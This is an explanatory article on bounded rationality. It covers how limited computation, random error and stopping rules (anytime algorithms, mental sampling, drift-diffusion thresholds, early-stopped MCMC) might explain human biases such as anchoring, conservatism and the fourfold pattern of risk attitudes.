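# Bounded rationality under time pressure: can limited computation explain human biases?

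## Biases, random errors and the cost of thinking

Bounded rationality is the study of how people judge and choose with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s in opposition to "economic man", an imaginary decision-maker who knows every option, foresees what each will lead to and works out the best one without effort. Experiments since the 1970s have found dozens of ways in which people regularly depart from that ideal.

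In the 2010s, several psychologists and computer scientists proposed that many of these differences arise because people stop thinking before they reach the exact answer. Stopping early is often sensible because thinking takes time, but an unfinished calculation can err in a predictable direction. A simpler explanation is that people work out the right answer and then make random mistakes. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because random mistakes can also shift the average answer in one direction.

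### Expected utility and three departures from it

The usual standard for a good choice is expected-utility theory. A person's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome would be for that person. To value an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome *x*, and *u*(*x*) is its utility. A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest *V*.

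*Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone who values every euro equally, it is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so that person should take it. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to zero. But utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who needs their last €10 to get home might give the loss a utility of −30 and the win a utility of 20. The original gamble is then worth −5, so that person should refuse it.

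So the theory allows caution but rules out inconsistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that the person can rank all the gambles without cycles. Another is that mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

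People systematically depart from the standards of probability theory and expected utility. Anchoring and the conjunction fallacy are among the most important examples here. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Falk Lieder describes anchoring as a pull on numerical estimates towards whatever number a person had in mind just beforehand, even an irrelevant one. The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, as when someone thinks rain with thunder is more likely tomorrow than rain. This is an error because every day with rain and thunder is also a day with rain.

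The last is the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People tend to seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and to avoid it when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this pattern in 25 graduate students. Each student chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts of money. They then repeated this with a second list of more closely spaced amounts, to narrow down the sure amount they found just as good as the gamble. Students who valued a gamble above its average payoff were seeking risk, and those who valued it below were avoiding risk.

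| Gamble | Average payoff (dollars) | Median value to students (dollars) | Risk-seeking choices in gambles of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 14 | 78% |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 78 | 10% |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 | 20% |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −84 | 87% |

The last column covers all gambles with a chance of 10% or less, or of 50% or more. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. A utility function in which each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before cannot produce this pattern, because it implies caution in every row.

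### Bias, noise and three explanations

A bias is an error that tends in one direction, so averaging many answers does not remove it. Noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question. Suppose a book has 300 pages. Someone who guesses 280, 330, 310 and 280 on four occasions is noisy but unbiased, since the guesses average 300. Someone who guesses 340, 345, 335 and 340 has little noise but a bias of 40 pages.

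Response noise, such as a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention, enters after the thinking is done. Computational noise arises during the thinking and carries over into later steps, as when a person misremembers a figure and then reasons from it. Tversky and Kahneman's data contained plenty of noise of one kind or another. The students valued six of the gambles again in a later session, and their two valuations of the same gamble had an average correlation of only .55, where 1 would mean that the earlier valuations predicted the later ones perfectly.

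In the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman attributed biases to heuristics, fast rules of thumb that often work and sometimes fail. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) object in *Resource-rational analysis* that researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often difficult to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. On the random-error account, people make the correct calculation, but noise distorts the answer. On the limited-computation account, people use a procedure that would come close to the correct answer given enough time, but they stop it at a sensible point, which saves time and leaves some error.

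The experimenter may also be wrong, either by applying the wrong standard or by asking a question that people understood differently. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, considered this possibility alongside momentary slips and limits on computation. They gave people most of the classic bias tasks and compared how individuals performed. Slips should occur more or less at random, whereas errors with a deeper cause should cluster in the same people. They concluded that slips were a minor factor and that computational limits explained the wrong answers on several tasks.

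This counts against slips as a general explanation, but perhaps less than it first appears, because some people may be more prone to slips than others, and then slips would cluster too. Also, evidence that people have limited computing power is not evidence that they make the best use of it.

### How random errors produce a bias

Random error can look like bias when the scale of possible answers has ends. Suppose the correct probability is 2%, and a person works this out but then slips by five percentage points, upwards or downwards with equal chance. The upward slip gives 7%. The downward slip would give −3%, which is not a possible answer, so the person says 0%. The two answers average 3.5%, which is higher than the correct 2%, even though upward and downward slips were equally likely.

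Lapses of attention can do more damage. Suppose that on one occasion in ten the person stops attending and names any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The average answer is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8%. In general, if the correct answer is *p* per cent and λ is the proportion of lapses,

$$\text{average answer} = (1-\lambda)\,p + 50\lambda$$

This pulls low probabilities up and high ones down, and leaves 50% unchanged. When the correct answer is 98%, the average answer is 93.2%. Psychologists call the tendency to give probabilities too close to 50% conservatism, and here it appears without any fault in the reasoning. Collecting more answers will not remove this pattern, so it meets the definition of a bias, even though random error can cause it.

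The same mechanism could produce something like the fourfold pattern in how people value gambles. A 5% chance of winning $100 has an average payoff of $5, near the bottom of the $0 to $100 range, so errors will mostly raise the value people give it. For a 95% chance, errors will mostly lower that value. With losses, the pull towards the middle of the range makes a small chance look worse than it is and a large chance look better, so the direction of the bias matches the table in all four rows.

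Two details in the data count against this explanation, at least if the errors are occasional lapses. The valuations in the table are medians, and lapses move a median much less than an average. With one lapse in ten, the median answer to the 2% question is still 2%. Also, a pull towards the middle should leave the value of an even chance of winning 100 dollars at 50 dollars, but the students' median value was 36. Something besides lapses must be affecting the answers, perhaps noise in the valuation itself or a real dislike of risk.

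### From Simon to resource-rational analysis

The limited-computation account predates the experiments on bias. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that limits on calculation should count among the fixed conditions of a choice, just as an animal's top speed does. In his example, a person selling a house receives offers one after another and takes the first that exceeds an acceptable price. Simon later called this strategy satisficing.

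The seller's best minimum price on any given day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by keeping the house and setting the best minimum prices from then on. Calculating it requires almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. Simon's seller instead starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. Simon considered including the cost of search in the calculation, which would allow for an optimal degree of persistence. He doubted that this would help much, because people don't generally know those costs.

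The British statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. In 1971 he defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Leonard Savage, another statistician, also saw the need to account for these costs. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person bets on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected-utility theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. But he suspected that allowing for deliberation costs would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

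Deciding how long to think also takes time and computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoided this problem by looking for the best program a given machine can run, rather than the best action or the best train of thought before each action. The bounded-optimal program is the one whose behaviour, including its delays, has the highest expected utility across the situations the machine will meet. In tournament chess, a program that tried to compute the perfect move in every position would lose on time. But some program must do at least as well under the clock as any other the machine can run, so the machine can meet this standard even if nobody knows which program that is.

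Lieder and Griffiths applied this idea to people and called the result resource-rational analysis. Their general formula, slightly simplified, is

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h] \Big)$$

*H* is the set of mental procedures that a person's brain can carry out. The net value of a procedure *h* is the expected utility of the judgment or action it leads to, minus the expected value of the time and mental capacity it takes up, which the person could have used for something else. The procedure with the highest net value, *h*\*, is the resource-rational one, and it may well be a simple rule of thumb. The disagreement with the heuristics tradition is therefore more about whether such rules are good ones for a mind with human limits than about whether people use them.

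Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimization, so a person facing a decision can use a procedure that suits it without solving this formula. This only partly answers Simon's doubt about unknown costs. Learning by trial and error can find an adequate procedure that takes little computation, even if nobody knows the costs, but it will do so imperfectly, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people to be perfectly resource-rational.

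A resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the person is solving, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, with the cost of running them and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure in that class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
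5. Revise the description of the problem or the assumed limits where the predictions fail, and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The fifth step is risky because a researcher who is free to adjust the assumed costs after seeing the data can make many errors look efficient. Lieder and Griffiths also allow the researcher to stop the analysis while people still differ substantially from the model, provided the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right using existing evidence. Tests are safest when the experimenter sets the cost of time.

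### Time costs, deadlines and what each account predicts

There are two common ways to put someone under time pressure. One is to impose a penalty for each second used, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The other is to set a deadline, so that an answer counts in full before it and for nothing afterwards. Russell and Subramanian proved that with a time penalty, the best procedure is the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty for its running time. With a known deadline, it is the one with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time.

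An invented example with three procedures makes the difference concrete.

| Procedure | Time | Expected reward | Net reward at €0.10 a second | Net reward at €0.50 a second | Net reward at €2 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 1 second | €6 | €5.90 | €5.50 | €4 |
| Rough estimate | 3 seconds | €9 | €8.70 | €7.50 | €3 |
| Careful calculation | 8 seconds | €10 | €9.20 | €6 | −€6 |

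As the price of each second rises, the best choice shifts from the careful calculation to the rough estimate and then to the guess. With a five-second deadline and no charge for time, the rough estimate is best. At €0.50 a second, tripling all the rewards makes the careful calculation better than the rough estimate (€26 against €25.50), so higher stakes justify more thought. Under the five-second deadline, higher rewards don't change the best choice, because the careful calculation still can't finish in time.

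If a bias comes from limited computation, it should grow when people are penalized more for taking time and shrink when they are penalized more for mistakes. Lieder derived this prediction for anchoring and reports that two experiments confirmed it. A model of such a bias must also correctly predict the direction of the error from the procedure it assumes.

If the bias comes from random error, a researcher should be able to calculate its size from how widely a person's repeated answers scatter and where the correct answer lies on the scale, without any further assumption. Symmetrical random errors don't explain why answers would lean towards an arbitrary number that the person has just heard. If the bias comes from a faulty rule of thumb, it should persist even with more time and higher stakes, for as long as the person keeps using the rule. The theorist also has to name the rule before seeing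 the answers.

A bias that grows when people hurry does not by itself show that limited computation causes it, because hurried people also make more random errors, and near the end of a scale more random errors produce more bias. Evidence on incentives poses a different problem for the limited-computation account. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee and defended this by citing an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer with several hundred people. Those who played a gamble for real gave essentially the same answers as those who did not, and took roughly as long to decide. That fits the account only if the prizes were too small to justify a slower procedure.

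## When to stop thinking: anytime algorithms and stopping rules

Judging whether someone stopped thinking at a sensible point requires a rule for when to stop. Computer scientists developed such rules in the late 1980s for machines that had to act before they could finish their calculations, and psychologists later applied them to people.

### Procedures that can stop at any moment

Many algorithms give no answer until they finish. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that always has an answer ready, whenever it is stopped, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and has to recognise each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right. If an object will reach the end in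 three seconds, an algorithm that needs four seconds is useless, but an anytime algorithm still gives its best guess.

Dean and Boddy described each algorithm by its performance profile, a curve of expected answer quality against time. The curve often flattens as it rises, so each second adds less than the one before. In that case, a robot with several objects to recognise should give each small slice of time to the object whose recognition would improve most.

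Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper from 1987, added the effect of delay. Horvitz imagined a computer in an intensive-care unit that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition, to decide whether to give a costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz therefore multiplied the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then declines, and the computer should stop at the peak even though the estimate is still improving.

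If the patient suddenly gets worse, the value of an answer falls faster with delay. A cruder method that improves quickly and then levels off can then reach a higher peak value than the more precise one. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule may do better than any calculation. This complicates the study of human errors, because a hurried person may have switched methods instead of cutting the usual one short.

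For a single method, the stopping rule compares the next step's benefit with its cost. If *Q*(*t*) is the expected value of the answer after time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the total cost of the time used, one should stop when

$$Q(t+\Delta) - Q(t) < C(t+\Delta) - C(t)$$

Suppose an answer is worth €4 after one second of thinking, €6 after two, €7 after three and €7.50 after four. If each second costs €0.75, it is best to stop after three, because the fourth adds only €0.50. If each second costs €1.50, it is best to stop after two.

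The rule can fail if the curve flattens before rising again, because a person who looks only one step ahead will stop where the flat stretch begins. It also covers only one procedure at a time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms, where the time has to be divided among them.

### Deciding by a few mental samples

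In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) applied this reasoning to people. They began with evidence that people often decide as if they had considered only one or two possibilities, and asked whether that could be a good policy.

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Given everything the driver knows, the bridge is the faster route with probability 0.7. Statisticians call such a probability, which combines earlier beliefs with the evidence, a posterior probability. The driver doesn't calculate it but imagines a few states of the traffic, each coming to mind as often as its posterior probability warrants. Each of these mental samples favours the bridge with probability 0.7, and the driver takes the route that most of them favour. With an odd number of samples *k*, the chance of choosing the bridge is

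$$q_k = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{\,i}(1-p)^{k-i}$$

With three samples, for example, all three favour the bridge with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, so at least two favour it with probability 0.784.

The best number of samples depends on how long each one takes compared with the action itself. The table below shows how many successes a person would have in the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples, when acting takes as long as 10 samples or 30.

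| Samples | Chance of choosing the better route | Better choices per 1,000 units (acting takes 10) | Better choices per 1,000 units (acting takes 30) | Chance that the chosen route is faster that day | Faster routes per 1,000 units (acting takes 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 0.500 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 63.6 | 22.6 | 0.580 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 60.3 | 23.8 | 0.614 | 18.6 |
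| 5 | 0.837 | 55.8 | 23.9 | 0.635 | 18.1 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 51.4 | 23.6 | 0.650 | 17.6 |

If the reward is for choosing the route with the better odds, one sample is best when acting takes 10 units, and five are best when it takes 30, because a longer action makes thinking a smaller part of the total time. The example also has a flat stretch. A second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss leaves accuracy at 0.7, so a driver who looked only one sample ahead would always stop at one.

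Vul and colleagues used a stricter measure, which the last two columns show. They counted a choice as right only if it turned out right on the occasion, and even the better route is slower on three days in ten. The chance of being right is then

$$q_k\,p + (1-q_k)(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.7, a driver who always chose the bridge would be right only 70% of the time. Further samples therefore help less, and drawing one sample is best even when acting takes as long as drawing 30. Penalties for mistakes make further samples more useful. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one wins, drawing five samples is best when acting takes as long as drawing 10.

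People seldom know *p* in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all its possible values, treating them as equally likely. A blind guess is then right 50% of the time, one sample raises this to 67%, three raise it to 70%, and infinitely many would raise it only to 75%. If a mistake loses as much as a correct answer earns, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Without a penalty, one sample stays best until acting takes almost 40 times as long. When samples are very slow, guessing without sampling is best. For example, if a person has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice earns a dollar, guessing earns $50 on average. If a sample also takes a second, there is time for only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy would earn only $50.

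These results are calculations about an ideal decision-maker, and they depend on how long a mental sample takes. Vul and colleagues suggested that acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample in a typical experiment, though they called this speculation. They reasoned that a trial lasts a few seconds, while considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds.

They got similar results for choices among up to 32 options, although with more options the best number of samples rises faster as each sample takes less time. The best number also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls. People's response times show the same logarithmic growth, known as Hick's law, and their accuracy also falls when the experimenter doesn't constrain it. This is some support for the theory, but other models of choice also produce Hick's law.

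For estimates on a continuous scale, the value of thinking depends on how precise the answer has to be. Vul and colleagues compared this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim is worthwhile only when the bin is across the room, not when it is an inch below the thrower's hand or when the throw is from the top of the Empire State Building, where success is a matter of luck.

### Probability matching

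A person who relies on one sample will choose an option as often as that option seems likely to be right. Psychologists had long known this pattern as probability matching. If one lever pays off on 70% of trials and another on the remaining 30%, the best policy is to pull the first every time, which wins 70% of the time. Many people pull it only about 70% of the time, so they win about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

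If people match because more thought isn't worth the time, they should choose the better option more often when more money is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 earlier studies. They measured the stakes as the extra money a participant could expect from always choosing the better option rather than matching. They then used the participants' choices to estimate how many samples the participants had taken. With *p* = 0.7, for example, someone who chooses the better option 84% of the time behaves like someone who keeps sampling until one option is two samples ahead. Higher stakes went with more samples (correlation .61, 95% confidence interval .28 to .81).

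This fits the theory, but random error could produce the same result. Someone who knows which lever is better, but picks at random on 60% of trials, will also pull it 70% of the time, and higher stakes may make people more attentive. The correlation is also across studies from different laboratories. And the probability *p* is used to calculate both the measure of stakes and the estimated number of samples, which may account for some of the correlation.

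A 2008 analysis by Noah Goodman and others gave Vul and colleagues better evidence against the idea that people reason ideally but occasionally slip. More than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, then sorted seven test items. The share of people who put an item in a given category matched the ideal calculation almost perfectly. But each person's seven answers were too closely related to look like ideal reasoning with occasional slips. Each person seemed to have picked one or a few sorting rules and applied them throughout, with more people picking the more probable rules.

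Another possibility is that each person knows only a few cases. Michael Mozer and colleagues raised this possibility about a study in which people predicted everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. They showed that the whole group's answers could be explained if each person remembered only two cases. Vul and colleagues replied that two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time passes between them and when the person has poorer working memory. Knowing only a few fixed cases would not explain either result, but both make sense if people sample from what they know and sometimes reuse an earlier sample.

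### What if the samples are poor?

The case for one sample assumes that samples are independent and come from the correct posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that producing even one such sample could take a lot of work. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method statisticians often use, starts from one guess and changes it step by step, and it may need many steps before its output no longer depends on that guess. If the mind works similarly, producing one good sample takes a long time, and a person who stops sooner saves time but gets a sample that still resembles the starting guess.

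Samples that resemble each other help less than independent ones. If every sample repeats the first, the driver picks the better route 70% of the time, however long they think. Samples that favour the wrong route more often than not are worse, because further thought makes the driver more likely to choose it. Suppose a vivid memory of a jam on the bridge gives each sample only a 45% chance of favouring the better route. The driver then picks the better route 45% of the time after one sample and only 41% of the time after five.

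People who draw only a few samples can also miss rare disasters. In Russian roulette, one chamber in six holds a bullet, and someone who imagines three independent outcomes will overlook the fatal one 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggested that people might deal with this by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. That would protect against disasters, but it would mean dropping the assumption that the samples reflect the posterior.

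The claim is also limited to certain kinds of thinking. People seem to use few samples when they say what they think is true, but more when they make graded judgments, such as how similar two things are. In simple visual and movement tasks, people often come much closer to the ideal.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Fixing the number of samples in advance is wasteful. If the first three of five samples agree, the last two can't change the majority. A better rule is to stop once the evidence for one answer is far enough ahead of the evidence for the other.

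The statistician Abraham Wald gave the exact form of this rule in the 1940s, and called it the sequential probability ratio test. As Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, explain, it keeps a running total. For each new piece of evidence *s*, one asks how probable it would be if answer A were correct and how probable it would be if B were correct, and adds the logarithm of the ratio:

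$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \log\frac{P(s_t \mid A)}{P(s_t \mid B)}$$

One chooses A when the total evidence reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. If the pieces of evidence are independent, no other rule with the same error rate needs fewer pieces on average.

For the driver, each sample adds or subtracts the same amount, so the test amounts to waiting until one route leads by a set number of samples *T*. The chance of choosing the better route is then

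$$\frac{p^T}{p^T+(1-p)^T}$$

With *p* = 0.7, stopping at a lead of two gives the correct answer 84.5% of the time and takes 3.4 samples on average. Always taking five samples gives the correct answer 83.7% of the time. Vul and colleagues found that using the more efficient stopping rule hardly changes their conclusion, since the best threshold still leads to very few samples.

The drift-diffusion model is a version of the test in which evidence arrives continuously. Holmes and Cohen (2014) describe it as what the test becomes in the limit, as the steps get smaller and more frequent. The balance of evidence *x* starts at zero and moves according to

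$$dx = A\,dt + c\,dW$$

Here *A* is the drift, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and *c dW* is random noise of size *c*. The person answers when *x* reaches +*z* or −*z*. Unlike response noise, this noise builds up during the decision. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, give the error rate and mean decision time as

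$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2Az/c^2}}, \qquad \text{decision time} = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{c^2}\right)$$

With *A* and *c* both equal to 1 and time in seconds, a threshold of 2 gives 1.8% errors and takes 1.93 seconds on average. A threshold of 1 gives 12% errors in 0.76 seconds, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 27% errors in 0.23 seconds. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. In the model, people lower the threshold when asked to hurry and raise it when asked to be careful.

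The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts that correct and incorrect answers take equally long on average, but in experiments they often don't. Researchers therefore usually let the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial, which fits the data better but moves the model away from the ideal test.

### When the threshold should fall

If the difficulty is known, each second of delay carries the same penalty and there is no deadline, the best evidence threshold for stopping stays constant. The expected benefit of continuing depends only on the current balance of evidence, not on the time already spent.

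A deadline changes this because the remaining samples become less able to alter the choice as time runs out. Suppose the driver has time for three more samples and the bridge leads by two. The tunnel could still win, so another sample has some value. If there were time for only two more, the tunnel could at best draw level, and the driver may as well stop. With one left, a lead of one is enough. So even if taking more time carries no penalty, the driver can stop once the lead equals the number of samples left, and the lead required shrinks as the deadline approaches.

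If people are unsure when the deadline will come, they should lower the threshold earlier. Suppose a person is 80% likely to be right now and would be 85% likely after another second, but there is a 10% chance that the deadline will pass in that second. Waiting gives a 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% chance of a correct answer in time, so the person should answer now.

The evidence threshold for deciding should sometimes fall over time even when there is no deadline. When questions differ in difficulty and the person can't tell in advance which are hard, a long period with no answer clearly ahead suggests that the question is hard. If each further second will probably bring little evidence, guessing may be better than thinking longer.

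### How haste enlarges a small leaning

Lowering the threshold from a neutral start causes more errors but doesn't favour either answer. Lowering it produces a bias when the person leans towards one answer before any evidence arrives. The drift-diffusion model represents that leaning as a starting point *x* above or below zero.

With no evidence either way, the balance moves up and down at random. On average it stays where it began, so the average of the two possible end points, weighted by their probabilities, must equal *x*. If the favoured answer wins with probability *P*, then *Pz* − (1 − *P*)*z* = *x*, which gives

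$$P = \frac{x+z}{2z}$$

A starting point of 0.2 gives the favoured answer a 60% chance when the threshold is 1, and a 70% chance when it is 0.5. If the threshold falls to 0.2, the person has already reached it and gives the favoured answer every time. The initial leaning is the same in each case, but a lower threshold allows less random movement to overturn it.

The effect remains when there is real evidence. The table again sets the drift and the noise to 1.

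| Threshold | Errors from a neutral start | Errors when the leaning is towards the correct answer | Errors when the leaning is towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 13% | 48% |

Halving the threshold widens the gap between the last two columns from 11 percentage points to 35. A hurried person whose first impression is wrong does barely better than chance. If the first impression is right, they make about as many errors as an unhurried person with no initial leaning.

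Random responding during lapses of attention would move the favoured answer's share closer to 50%, whereas a lower threshold moves it further from 50%. So if people choose the favoured answer more often when hurried, lapses alone can't explain it.

The best starting point leans toward whichever answer is correct more often. With these numbers, a leaning of 0.2 is right when the favoured answer is correct 60% of the time. The same leaning is a bias if it comes from something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

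### Do people stop at the best time?

If rewards depend on how many correct answers a person gives in a fixed period, there is a single best threshold. Bogacz and colleagues defined the reward rate as

$$\text{reward rate} = \frac{1-\text{ER}}{\text{DT} + T_0 + D + \text{ER}\times D_p}$$

ER is the error rate and DT is the decision time. *T*₀ is the time needed to see the stimulus and press a key, *D* is the pause before the next question, and *D*ₚ is an extra pause after a mistake. A longer pause raises the best threshold, because there are fewer questions and each one matters more. If drift and noise are both 1, there is no extra pause after mistakes, and *T*₀ and *D* add up to one second, the best threshold is about 0.40 and gives 31% errors. If *T*₀ and *D* add up to three seconds instead, the best threshold is about 0.84 and gives 16% errors.

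Bogacz and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 20 adults watched a cloud of dots, 11% of which moved together at any moment, and judged whether those dots were moving left or right. In the second, 60 adults judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid of 100 cells. Easy grids held 40 or 60 asterisks and hard ones 47 or 53. The researchers paid one cent for each correct answer and promised $100 to the highest earner in each group of 20. Each block of questions lasted a fixed time, so slower participants had fewer chances to earn. In three conditions, the pause between questions was half a second, one second or two seconds. In a fourth, it was half a second, plus another second and a half after a mistake.

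In both experiments, people adjusted in the right direction, taking more time and making fewer errors when the pauses were longer. They also took longest, relative to the pauses, when the task was hard enough to produce an error rate of 15% to 20%, close to the 18% that the theory predicts. On easier questions the answer soon becomes clear, and on much harder ones extra time is wasted.

But their thresholds were too high on average. In the second experiment this was clear in seven of the eight combinations of pause and difficulty. Among the tenth of participants who earned the least across the two experiments, some took about ten times as long to decide as other people. Also, only the sum of the two pauses should affect the best threshold. People should therefore have behaved the same way with a two-second pause as with a half-second pause and an extra 1.5 seconds after mistakes, but they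 didn't, at least on average.

The theory fit the highest earners much better. Participants with above-median earnings in the second experiment treated the two conditions alike, and their thresholds differed clearly from the best ones in only one of the eight combinations. Bogacz and colleagues concluded that a substantial minority of participants, about 30% to 50%, set thresholds that maximise reward. But selecting participants by earnings is partly circular. People earn more when their thresholds are closer to the best one, so the highest earners were bound to fit the theory better than the rest. Their results show that some people can reach the best threshold, but not that people generally aim for it.

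One explanation for why so many people were too careful is that they valued being right for its own sake. Bogacz and colleagues added a weight for accuracy to the reward rate, and this predicts higher thresholds. A researcher can choose the weight to fit any one result within a certain range, so the test is whether the same weight fits several levels of difficulty and several lengths of pause.

Another explanation is that people misjudge time and allow for this. In the example with three seconds between decisions, setting the threshold 0.4 too high reduces the reward by about 3%, while setting it 0.4 too low reduces it by about 6%. Someone who is unsure where the best threshold lies should therefore favour a higher, more cautious one. If so, behaviour that looks inefficient may be sensible for a person who can't measure time precisely.

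Later findings are also mixed. Holmes and Cohen describe experiments in which people came close to the best trade-off and others in which they did not. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, a 2015 reanalysis of earlier data, reports near-optimal reward rates when people combined information from several senses. Participants quickly adjusted their trade-off from trial to trial, depending on which senses were involved.

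These experiments used sensory evidence, so they don't show how long people spend on imagined cases or remembered facts. But if people are too careful with these as well, they should make smaller errors than an efficient stopping rule predicts. A theory that attributes a bias to stopping early therefore needs evidence that people stop as early as it assumes.

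## Anchoring as a search that stops early

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped on. They then asked for the percentage itself. People gave higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, even though the number had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people take the number as a starting point, adjust it towards something more plausible and usually stop too soon.

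Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman turned this suggestion into a mathematical model. Each adjustment takes time and the early ones improve the estimate most, so a sensible person stops while the estimate is still biased toward the starting point. The model specifies the search, the penalty for the time each step takes and the stopping rule, so researchers can calculate how large the bias should be and when it should grow.

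### The search, step by step

The model assumes that people assign a probability to each possible value of the unknown quantity and answer by drawing a mental sample from those probabilities. Drawing a sample directly requires the probability of every value, which can take far too much computation. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) explains that Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the step-by-step method mentioned earlier, avoids this problem because it needs only the ratio of two probabilities at a time.

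The model uses a common form of MCMC called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Start at the anchor.
2. Propose a random change, with equal chances of going up or down.
3. If the new value is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move to it only some of the time.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then report the current value.

The chance of accepting a proposed change δ to the current estimate *x* is

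$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x+\delta)}{p(x)}\right)$$

Psychologists have asked people how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun, a question that brings to mind the 365 days of an Earth year. Suppose someone's beliefs about the answer follow a bell curve centred on 700 days, with a standard deviation of 100 days. Their search started at 365 and has reached 405, and each proposed step is equally likely to be 20 days up or down. They always accept a step up, because 425 is more probable than 405. A step down to 385 is only 0.54 times as probable, so they accept it 54% of the time. From 405, the estimate therefore rises by an average of 4.6 days per proposed step. Near 700 days, they accept steps in either direction almost equally often, so the estimate moves up and down with little overall trend.

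The search has to accept some steps to less probable values, or it would climb to the most probable value and stay there. Because it accepts them, a long enough search visits each value in proportion to its probability, wherever it started. The person still reports only one draw from the belief, and if the belief is bell-shaped, the average error of one draw is about 1.4 times that of the centre. With unlimited time, the answer would therefore still contain some noise but no bias towards the anchor.

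### Why it pays to stop early

The best number of steps minimises the expected error plus the cost of the time used:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{x}_t - x| + \gamma t \Big)$$

Here *x* is the true value, the other *x* is the estimate after *t* steps, and γ is the cost of each step. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) used an earlier version of the model and showed that, under mild conditions, the bias after *t* steps is at most *M* × *r*ᵗ, where *M* depends on the starting point and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of time costs. Statisticians often run such a search for thousands of steps and throw away the early values, which are still biased towards the starting point.

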